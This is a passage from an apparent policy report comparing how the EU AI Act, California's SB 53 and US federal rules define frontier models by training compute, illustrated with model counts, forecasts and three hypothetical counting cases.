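The same disagreement continued at the conference Keith covered in December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who has proposed a frontier AI bill there, criticised a three-year preemption provision in the federal proposal because it would leave states unable to respond to new risks. He accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which the compute thresholds are largely meant to address. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one national standard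 and warned that conflicting state definitions would be especially costly for smaller businesses. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and override state laws only where they directly conflict with federal ones.

California, New York and the federal bill currently define a frontier model in nearly the same way, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and almost the same list of what to count. That could change if California's Legislature acts on its yearly review or a federal regulator raises the threshold.

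In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would apply to the most capable models, but the senators had not published its text, so it was unclear whether they would identify those models by training compute.

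## Whether the thresholds still pick out the most advanced models, 2025 to 2026

When EU negotiators chose 10^25 operations in December 2023, only a handful of companies were using that much compute to train a model, and no known model had reached the American threshold of 10^26. Developers have since trained models with much more compute, so more models exceed a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer among the best. They have also learned to get more capability from each operation, which means capable models can stay below the threshold.

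### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public count, which lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch cannot confidently rule them out. The list ends around mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face. Where developers had published enough about a model's design, data or hardware, it calculated training compute by the standard methods. For many other language models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute was known, used the curve to convert each new score into a compute estimate, and took the median across benchmarks.

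To test this second method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method is likely to overestimate compute whenever a developer trains more efficiently than its rivals, because a better score produces a higher estimate.

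| Epoch AI's grade for the estimate | Models on the list | Models put above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | None |
| Speculative, with a figure | 2 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Speculative, without a figure | 8 | Unknown |

xAI's Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. Even if the true total were a third of that, the model would still exceed the American threshold. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is much less certain. Epoch AI puts it at 1.5 × 10^26 but considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible.

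The count under EU law could differ from 33. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, but the European Commission would treat any of them that share a pre-training run as one model.

Other published counts conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy website, cited Epoch AI's April 2026 data as showing 12 notable models above 10^25. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30 and described this as more than a doubling. Epoch AI had already listed 33 models the year before, so the jump cannot reflect new training runs. Those 33 models came from 12 developers, so the earlier figure may have been a count of developers mistaken for a count of models. For 10^26, counts from the same spring range from none to a few. The count of none was already out of date, because xAI had released Grok-3 in February 2025.

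### Forecasts for 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread below it much as they had been since 2010. It counted a base model and the versions made from it by further training as one model.

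The forecasts for 2027 range from about 10 models to about 80. In the low scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building but disappointing results stop investment from growing. In the high scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many more developers train models near the frontier. By 2030, the forecast is 61 models in the low scenario and 528 in the high scenario.

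Nobody has published a complete count for late 2026, so these forecasts cannot yet be checked. The two models on the mid-2025 list fit any of the scenarios. However, the trend behind the median forecast suggests that training runs of 10^26 operations are no longer unusual. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold in the year after Grok-3, as that forecast assumed, it would have reached about 2.1 × 10^27 operations by February 2026. A model trained with a tenth of that compute would still be at about twice the American threshold and 21 times the EU one.

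Epoch AI concluded that regulators using a compute threshold would have to either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

### DeepSeek-V3, a capable model below both thresholds

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the architecture method gives

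C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and was comparable to leading closed ones. Llama had come out five months earlier and had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly 12 times as many as V3. Llama is a better comparison than GPT-4o because Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute partly from its test scores, so using that estimate to show that scores no longer track compute would be circular.

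The formula leaves out attention, later training and any private synthetic data. Together, these would have had to add 6.7 × 10^24 operations, twice the pre-training compute, for V3 to reach the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning added far less than that. For R1, which DeepSeek made from V3, later training took about 20% of the budget, which would bring the total to only about 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

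A provider in this position would not have to notify the European Commission, so the model would enter the top tier only if the Commission designated it. Erben and colleagues accept such gaps, arguing that a threshold does not have to be perfect when the regulator has another way to cover a model. SB 53 includes no equivalent power, so a Californian company could train a model like V3 without becoming a frontier developer.

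DeepSeek's V3 showed that developers can differ about tenfold in how much compute they need for similar results, a difference as large as the gap between the EU and American thresholds. But one model does not show that compute has stopped mattering. DeepSeek could have trained a better model with the same methods and ten times the compute, and developers have usually used their efficiency gains that way. Erben and colleagues also cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those with larger training runs were clearly better at predicting text.

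### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

According to Erben and colleagues, pre-training compute correlates strongly with how well a model predicts text but only weakly with its average performance across many practical tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning can greatly improve a particular skill with relatively little compute. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons is concerned with particular skills, which total training compute predicts least well.

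The laws count each operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training. Two models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each could therefore have very different abilities if one developer used nearly all of them for pre-training and the other used half for reinforcement learning to train its model to write software.

None of the laws counts the compute a model uses to answer its users' questions. Reasoning models such as o1 produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, which improves their results on hard problems. A model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^15 to write 100,000. The longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails, but the model's training total stays the same. Epoch AI did not estimate the compute of reasoning models from their scores, because the relationship it found between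 scores and compute in other models may not hold for them.

One argument for leaving out the compute a model uses to answer customers is that the developer knows the training total before release, whereas customers decide how long the model works on their problems. How well a model answers after a long attempt also depends on what it learned in training, and Erben and colleagues consider extensive pre-training a prerequisite for the later techniques used in the best models. A training-compute threshold therefore still identifies models that could become very capable with enough time to work on a problem, but it is less useful for ranking them.

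### More efficient pre-training

Better data, model designs and training methods also steadily reduce the pre-training compute needed for a given level of capability, according to Erben and colleagues. A model trained with 10^26 operations is therefore likely to be more capable now than it would have been when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. For this reason, Epoch AI did not infer the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its test scores. The model came out later than the others, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

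Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would offset only about 18 months of growth.

Regulators have little direct evidence of how fast efficiency is improving. Measuring it means training models with and without a particular technique, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. They ask whether enforcement authorities could pay for a few targeted experiments.

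### The case for raising the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues advised the European Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably did not pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's list supports this point, as it includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model at about 1.0 × 10^25, and a model from Saudi oil company Aramco at 1.1 × 10^25. Neither was close to the frontier by 2025.

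They also argued that a regulator can thoroughly examine only a limited number of models, and that compute thresholds work best for finding the top 10 to 20. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. That is about one for each model Epoch AI had listed a year earlier.

The Commission's limited capacity is only a partial reason to raise the threshold, because providers must do most of the testing and risk assessment. The Commission does not need to evaluate every model in the tier and could concentrate on the newest. Raising the threshold would also free providers from duties for some models that are still highly capable. In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered two of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, far fewer than the 10 to 20 that the experts had in mind.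 By the start of 2027, it would cover more than 20 if the median forecast is right.

No fixed number would select 10 to 20 models for long, so Erben and colleagues recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year, taking into account how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. They also described a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and would have covered six of the 25 models.

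A threshold that moves with the largest training run would save the Commission from repeatedly amending the law. But a developer planning a run could not be sure whether its model would be above the threshold, because a competitor's larger model might raise it before the run finished. Setting the threshold would also require knowing the size of the largest run, and most developers keep the size of their runs secret. Reviews twice a year are more predictable, though they could still change a model's status during training.

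Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The only EU developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large is estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both from the presumption. But a model's risks do not depend on where its developer is based, and a European provider with a weak model can already try to rebut the presumption, although this takes time and money and the duties apply until the Commission accepts the rebuttal.

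Some companies or their representatives wanted the change even sooner. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26 before the duties began that August. It called 10^25 too blunt. It also warned that counting every modification towards the threshold could discourage a developer just below 10^25 from making small safety improvements. A higher threshold would shift that problem to models just below the new limit.

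### The case for lowering it

If the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023 would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 by December 2026 to cover models of the same capability, and it would then include DeepSeek-V3.

A lower threshold would also include many ordinary models. Training Qwen-2 took 3.0 × 10^24 operations, and training Meta's Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24. The number of models covered rises quickly as the threshold falls. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations. Small companies and universities could afford some of these runs, so a lower threshold could bring them into scope.

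Erben and colleagues set out this argument without adopting it. They note that a capability can become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance when defenders use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. A model that was alarming in 2023 may not justify the same duties in 2026. But this depends on the danger, because better software defences don't stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. A falling threshold makes more sense for risks where protection improves slowly.

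Much of the disagreement is about what the thresholds are for. A regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities needs to see the largest models and can let the threshold rise. But if the aim is to control access to a known dangerous capability, the regulator also has to cover smaller and cheaper models as they acquire it, and there may be too many of those to supervise.

### Testing capabilities or regulating companies

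A capability test would be a more direct measure of what regulators care about than compute is. The submission in the German register called such tests the best measure and proposed letting providers choose one instead of the compute threshold. It advised against relying on them fully in 2025, because there was no standard set and models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests.

A capability test can miss large gains, depending on how it is designed. For modified models, the submission proposed comparing performance with the original across categories such as reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and autonomy, and treating the change as insignificant if the new model did no better in most of them. A model could become much better at acting autonomously and the change would still count as insignificant, provided that it did not improve in the other categories. Test results also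 arrive only after training, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to choose easy tests or hold back the model's performance. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide which of them need the strictest duties. The EU's rebuttal procedure already works roughly this way, but only for models above the threshold.

Another option is to regulate companies by their size or research spending, as the FRONTIER Act would in its upper tiers. Erben and colleagues attribute some of the difficulties with compute to regulating individual models, since it is increasingly unclear when one model ends and another begins. A law that covered everything a large developer trains would apply however the company divided its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and whether or not it released the result.

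But a spending threshold has the same weakness as a compute threshold. An efficient developer can build a powerful model without reaching it, while a large company might exceed it by building many harmless models, so the law would still need a way to decide which of the company's models require testing. California combines the two approaches by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold.

### The Commission's review

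According to Bertuzzi, the European Commission planned to brief member states' representatives on an update to the threshold at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold.

There is no public account of what the Commission told the member states about the threshold. ERTICO, a transport technology organisation, republished part of the Commission's October 2025 report on an AI Board meeting. The excerpt mentions an update on the first months of the rules for general-purpose models, but gives no new threshold or timetable.

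In February 2026, an internal Commission note set priorities for the year's secondary legislation under the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on the note, lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. The Commission therefore seemed more ready to reconsider the threshold than the factors it uses to designate models.

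The law requires an amendment only "when necessary", so a review does not have to lead to a change, and the Commission has considerable freedom over timing. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months.

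No delegated act changing the threshold is known as of 5 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes discussions on 18 November about new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, but does not list the threshold among the topics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the meeting six days later and reported no such act either. It also describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute claims, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare.

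The Commission has reasons to delay raising the threshold. It gained the power to impose fines only in August 2026, and raising it during investigations of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could look like a retreat, even though both companies' largest models would probably remain above 10^26. But while the Commission waits, providers of older or weaker models must prepare for duties that it might later remove, and it must handle their notifications.

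### What a move to 10^26 would align

Raising the EU figure to 10^26 would give the EU and California the same threshold, but developers would still have to calculate two totals. The EU would count compute used to generate private synthetic data, which SB 53 probably leaves out. A developer that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 10^25 to generate private training text would report 1.05 × 10^26 in the EU, which is over the threshold. In California its total would probably be 9.5 × 10^25, which is just under the threshold.

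The legal effects would also still differ. Under EU law, a provider could argue that a model above 10^26 lacked high-impact capabilities, which is no defence under SB 53's definition. The Commission could also designate a model far below that threshold, and the provider's revenue would not affect the model's status.

The change would also raise the limit for companies that modify another developer's systemic-risk model but cannot find out its original compute. The European Commission's fallback rule lets these companies use up to a third of the EU threshold, so their limit would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to 3.3 × 10^25. SB 53 has no such limit.

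If the EU changed its threshold to match California's, even that match might not last. California's first annual recommendations on its definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature could change the state's threshold soon after the EU had matched it.

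## The same models counted under each law

Even if the EU and California both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, a model could exceed it under one set of rules but not the other. The table compares four sets of rules on eleven points. "Stated" means that the text gives the answer, "implied" that the answer follows from the wording, and "silent" that the text leaves the point open.

| Point | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 reporting proposal | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
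|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Integer or floating-point operations (stated) | Integer or floating-point operations (stated) | Floating-point operations (stated) | Integer or floating-point operations (stated) |
| Fine-tuning | Silent | Counts (stated) | Counts (stated) | Counts (stated) |
| Reinforcement learning | Silent | Counts (stated) | Counts (implied) | Counts (stated) |
| Generating private synthetic data | Silent | Does not count (implied) | Counts (stated) | Silent |
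| Generating public synthetic data | Silent | Does not count (implied) | Does not count (stated) | Silent |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Silent | Does not count (implied) | Does not count (stated) | Does not count (implied) |
| Merged weights | Silent | Each run stands alone (implied) | The compute behind all the weights counts (stated) | Silent |
| Failed runs | Silent | Each run stands alone (implied) | Do not count if only people learn from them (stated) | Do not count (implied) |
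| Later updates by the same developer | Probably count (implied) | Silent | Count (stated) | Count (stated) |
| Another company's base model | Silent | Does not count (implied) | Counts if the modifier becomes the provider (stated) | Counts towards the model's total (implied) |
| Permitted error | Silent | Silent | 30% of the estimate (stated) | Silent |

Ten of the eleven answers are explicit in the EU guidelines, four in SB 53, three in the 2024 proposal and one in the executive order. But the guidelines, unlike SB 53, do not bind the courts.

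SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, so a developer that averages the weights of two separately trained models cannot tell from the text whether to count one run or both. Failed runs are easier to classify because an experiment whose weights the developer discards is neither the finished model's original training run nor a modification of it.

The three cases below are hypothetical, with figures chosen to show where the rules differ. They assume floating-point arithmetic except in the discussion of integers.

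### Case 1: a model trained partly on private synthetic data

A developer pre-trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning takes another 2.0 × 10^25, including producing and scoring the model's attempts. The developer also uses 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private training text, 0.2 × 10^25 to train a reward model and 1.0 × 10^25 on failed experiments. The table gives all amounts in units of 10^25 operations.

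| Activity | Compute used | EU total | SB 53 total without synthetic data | SB 53 total with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed experiments | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11.9 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

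The EU total is 1.07 × 10^26, which the provider would round to 1.1 × 10^26 in its notification. The disputed items don't affect the model's status under EU law, because pre-training alone used more than seven times the threshold.

In California, this is a frontier model only if synthetic data is counted. Counting it raises the total from 9.2 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26, which brings the model under SB 53. The narrower reading, which excludes synthetic data, is probably better, but no court has ruled on it.

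A court that counted synthetic data would also have to decide whether to count discarded output. A model of the same size could generate about 19 trillion tokens with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If the developer used only a tenth of them, generating that tenth would have taken 0.15 × 10^25 operations. Counting only those operations would give a California total of 9.35 × 10^25, still below the threshold. The European Commission expressly includes discarded data, but SB 53 has no such rule.

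The boundary between synthetic data and reinforcement learning is also unclear. A developer might have the model write ten answers to each question, then train it on the best one. If the developer repeats this with each improved version of the model, the process resembles reinforcement learning, which SB 53 includes by name. If the developer does it once and stores the answers as a data set, it looks more like generating synthetic data. Reclassifying a little over half of the synthetic-data compute in case 1 as reinforcement learning would raise the California total above 10^26. The EU total would stay the same because EU law counts both activities when the data is private.

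The other two items matter less. Training a reward model is arguably part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning, but including it would raise the two California totals only to 9.4 × 10^25 and 1.09 × 10^26, which moves neither across the threshold. Including the failed experiments would raise the lower total to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold, but the case for counting them is weak because those operations did not train the finished model.

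The developer must choose a reading before training ends. California's law covers developers that intend to use enough compute, so a developer that has already planned these amounts faces the uncertainty from the first day of training.

Under Executive Order 14110, it would have been unclear how to count synthetic data, as before, and also whether reinforcement learning counted. The 2024 proposal would probably not have required a report, because pre-training and reinforcement learning totaled only 9.2 × 10^25 operations, even if they formed a single run.

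### Integers and the definition of an operation

The American rules count integer operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. This could matter in case 1 if the developer used integer operations to generate its synthetic data. Developers often quantise a finished model, which means storing its weights in a coarser number format to make it cheaper to run, and some of these formats use integers.

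If all 1.5 × 10^25 operations for synthetic data were integer operations, a literal reading of the AI Act would leave them out, and the EU total would fall to 9.2 × 10^25. A California court that counted synthetic data would still reach 1.07 × 10^26. California's total would then be higher than the EU's, although the EU's is usually expected to be higher.

The European Commission's guidelines leave open whether integer operations count. They require providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", which covers 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers but does not mention integers. To include them, the Commission could rely on its general rule that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts. A provider could reply that the Act specifies floating-point operations and that guidelines cannot change the unit.

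At the current EU threshold, the dispute would affect the model in case 1 only if more than 90% of the counted operations used integers. At a threshold of 10^26, about 7% would be enough.

The definition of an operation could have a larger effect. These totals count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, the industry convention that the Federal Register proposal adopted. The executive order's definition could suggest counting storage of the result as a third. The 9.2 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and reinforcement learning would then become about 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold even without synthetic data.

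SB 53 uses the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" but does not repeat the order's definition. The industry convention is the more natural reading, since SB 53 never mentions assignments.

### Case 2: a model that grows through updates

A company trains a model with 6.0 × 10^25 operations and later updates it three times, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations each time. Each update builds on the previous version, so the running totals are 7.5 × 10^25, 9.0 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26. The model passes 10^26 two-thirds of the way through the third update.

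The EU and California both add up the compute used for the updates. In the EU, the original model already exceeds the threshold, so the updates do not change its status. In California, the model becomes a frontier model during the third update, so the company must publish the report that SB 53 requires for new frontier models before or when it releases that version. It can release the first two updated versions without one.

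It is less clear when the company becomes a frontier developer. If it decides on each update separately, it probably becomes one when it starts the third. If it planned all three updates from the beginning, it arguably intended to use more than 10^26 operations from the first day of pre-training. Two companies could train identical models on the same dates and come under SB 53 at different times because their plans differed.

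Executive Order 14110 would probably have covered the final version. The 2024 proposal would have covered it only if the original training and all three updates formed a single run. The three updates together used 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the proposal's threshold.

SB 1047 might also have missed this model. In the June 2024 text analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the separate fine-tuning threshold applied only to models the bill already covered, and the original model here was too small to be covered. The bill did not make clear whether fine-tuning also counted towards the main 10^26 threshold. SB 53 explicitly includes later training in the total.

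Under the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines, a provider's own changes would have created a new model if they used more than a third of the original training compute, according to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Each update in case 2 uses a quarter, so none would have created a new model. A single update of 4.5 × 10^25 would have done so, even though the final total was the same. The Commission dropped this test for a provider's own updates and kept a one-third test for changes made by other companies.

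The final guidelines also leave unclear whether a large update starts a new model. A model's lifecycle begins with a "large pre-training run", described as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities. An update of 1.5 × 10^25 operations on varied new text might fit that description. The compute total would probably stay the same, because providers must include the compute behind any existing weights they reuse, but the updated version could need its own notification and documentation.

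If the company made three parallel versions instead of successive updates, each would probably total 7.5 × 10^25 under SB 53, but the EU total could still be 1.05 × 10^26.

### Case 3: a second company fine-tunes a frontier model

One company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and another uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune it. If the model has 400 billion parameters, 10^24 operations are enough to train all of them on about 420 billion tokens. At Clark's March 2024 prices, the fine-tuning would cost about $700,000 if it used 8-bit numbers.

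A company can reduce the compute for fine-tuning by freezing most of the model's parameters and training only the rest. But Erben and colleagues estimate that each frozen parameter still takes about four operations per token instead of six, because the text must still run through it and the error signal must still pass back. Fine-tuning this way on the same 420 billion tokens would therefore take at least 6.7 × 10^23 operations.

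Under the EU's indicative test, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or 4.0 × 10^25 operations. It has used a fortieth of that, so the original company remains the only provider. The European Commission makes large modifiers responsible on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive changes will affect systemic risk. In its FAQ, it describes the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

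The second company would also be below the fallback limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which applies if it cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. The result could change if it also used 5 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data. The cumulative count appears to apply to modifications of systemic-risk models, so its total would be 6 × 10^24, which is 5% of the original model's compute but almost twice the fallback limit. Its status would then depend on whether it could find out or estimate the original model's compute.

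Read literally, SB 53 adds the original training run to the fine-tuning, for a total of 1.21 × 10^26 operations, so the modified version is a frontier model. The second company is probably not a frontier developer, because it used so little compute itself. If a court attributed the whole sum to the second company, even a small business would have to publish information about its version and report serious incidents. A bank with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also need a framework for managing catastrophic risk, despite having done less than 1% of the training.

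Under the narrower reading, another company's modified version of a model could be a frontier model for which no developer has to report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and it is unclear whether this includes versions modified by another company.

SB 1047 would have been clearer, provided that the original model's compute cost more than $100 million. The second company used a thirtieth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so its version would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have kept some responsibility. The table shows how the results change if the second company uses more compute.

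| Compute used by the second company | Provider under the EU test? | Developer of a new covered model under SB 1047? | Frontier developer under SB 53's narrower reading? | Frontier developer if SB 53's whole sum counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2024 federal proposal would probably have treated the first three amounts as SB 53's narrower reading does, because it counted each company's own training runs. It would have required a report for the last amount if the company used it in a single run.

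### Effects of the threshold and the counting rule

After the second update in case 2, the EU and California both count 9.0 × 10^25 operations. The model is above the EU threshold and below California's only because the thresholds differ.

In Case 1, the total is 1.07 × 10^26 under the EU's counting rule and 9.2 × 10^25 under California's. Both totals are far above the EU threshold of 10^25, so the choice of rule makes no difference there. Only the EU total exceeds 10^26, so if the EU raised its threshold to that level, the disputed items would determine whether this model crosses the threshold in Europe as well.

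It would also make the disagreement between the Commission and its expert advisers affect whether the presumption applies to case 1. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data, which would lower the count to about 9.2 × 10^25, so the presumption would not apply. The presumption would apply at the same threshold under the Commission's counting rule.

The counting rule can determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it. If every amount in case 1 were a tenth as large, the Commission would count 1.07 × 10^25 operations and presume that the model had high-impact capabilities. Under SB 53's narrower rule, the count would be 9.2 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold.

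In case 3, the outcome depends mainly on who is responsible for the two companies' compute. The modified model took more than 10^26 operations in total under either law's counting method. The EU assigns responsibility by comparing the second company's compute with the original model's, while under SB 53 the test is probably the second company's own total. This difference would remain even if both laws had the same threshold and the same rule on synthetic data.

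### What a 30% margin does to the result

If the provider in case 1 reports 1.07 × 10^26, the EU's 30% margin means the true total could be anywhere from about 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.39 × 10^26. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the EU threshold of 10^25, so the margin doesn't affect the model's status there. But the range includes 10^26, so the margin could affect whether the model crosses a threshold set at that level.

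The duty to notify depends on the provider's estimate, so two providers with identical models could make different estimates in good faith, and only one might have to notify.

A 30% error can change a model's status at a threshold of 10^26 only if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26. All the totals for case 1 are in this range. The EU total would fall to the threshold if the true figure were only 7% lower, and California's lower total would reach it if the true figure were only 9% higher.

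Ordinary differences between estimation methods are larger than that. If the architecture method gave 9.2 × 10^25 for case 1, a hardware estimate higher by the average factor of 1.4 would be about 1.3 × 10^26. Reporting the geometric mean of the two would reduce the gap from either estimate to about 18%, which is still enough to change the result.

SB 53 has no such margin. It protects developers whose false statements about catastrophic risk were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not mention compute estimates. A court might therefore have to decide how to treat a developer that reasonably estimated 9.2 × 10^25 operations and later found it had used 1.02 × 10^26.

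In case 2, the 30% margin makes it uncertain when, or even whether, the model passes 10^26. If the true amounts were 30% higher than the company's estimates, the model would pass 10^26 early in the second update. If they were 30% lower, its total after all three updates would be only about 7.4 × 10^25, and it would never become a frontier model.

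## Whether one international registry could reconcile the rules

A registry is a shared record to which developers or governments report large training runs or models. An international registry could spare developers from filing the same facts several times and help each government learn about models trained elsewhere. Some of its contents might come from reports developers already have to file.

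### What developers file now

| Filing | Recipient | Timing | Public? | Training compute included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification of a systemic-risk model | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25, usually before training | No, although the Commission must publish a list of these models | Yes |
| EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Kept up to date | No | Yes |
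| SB 53 risk framework, for large developers | Developer's website | Reviewed every year | Yes | Not required |
| SB 53 transparency report | Developer's website | By the model's release | Yes | Not required |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use, for large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No | Not required |
| SB 53 report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | No | Not required |

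The EU can obtain compute figures even for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that the technical documentation for general-purpose models must cover the computing resources used, training time and energy consumption, whether or not a model poses systemic risk.

California's SB 53 does not require advance notice of a training run, so a developer can train a frontier model for months without telling the state. The law's transparency report covers details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Filing one implies that the developer counted more than 10^26 operations, but the developer need not disclose the total. New York's amended act is similar. In 2024, BIS proposed quarterly federal notices that would have filled this gap, but they never took effect.

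A registry would therefore have to get its compute figures from EU notifications or from a new reporting requirement. Developers send those notifications to the Commission in confidence, so the Commission would need legal authority or the developers' consent to share them.

### A common threshold

The simplest registry would use one threshold for every member, such as 10^26 operations. The members would also need a common counting rule, because case 1 from the earlier comparison totals 1.07 × 10^26 operations under the EU's rule and probably 9.2 × 10^25 under California's.

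The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends counting every numerical operation equally, whether floating-point or integer and whatever its precision. That would remove the difference between the American and EU units. Like the Commission, the Forum leaves out discarded versions and activations recomputed to save memory. It would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. This is stricter than the EU's 30% margin, but the EU's margin covers the whole estimate, while the Forum's examples are small terms in the arithmetic, such as normalisation steps.

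But the brief does not mention synthetic data, which decides case 1, so adopting it word for word would not change the current positions of California and the EU on that case. Like any standard written by the companies it would bind, the brief may also favor those companies, so its more lenient proposals need separate scrutiny.

A common rule on synthetic data would be hard to adopt. The European Commission can rewrite its guidelines but not recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in the training-compute total. California would need a court ruling or a new statute to settle its position.

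### The lowest threshold as an entry point

A registry could instead record every model above the lowest threshold, currently the EU's 10^25 FLOP, and let each government apply its own threshold. The developer in case 1 would then file before training, so California would learn of the model long before any SB 53 filing was due.

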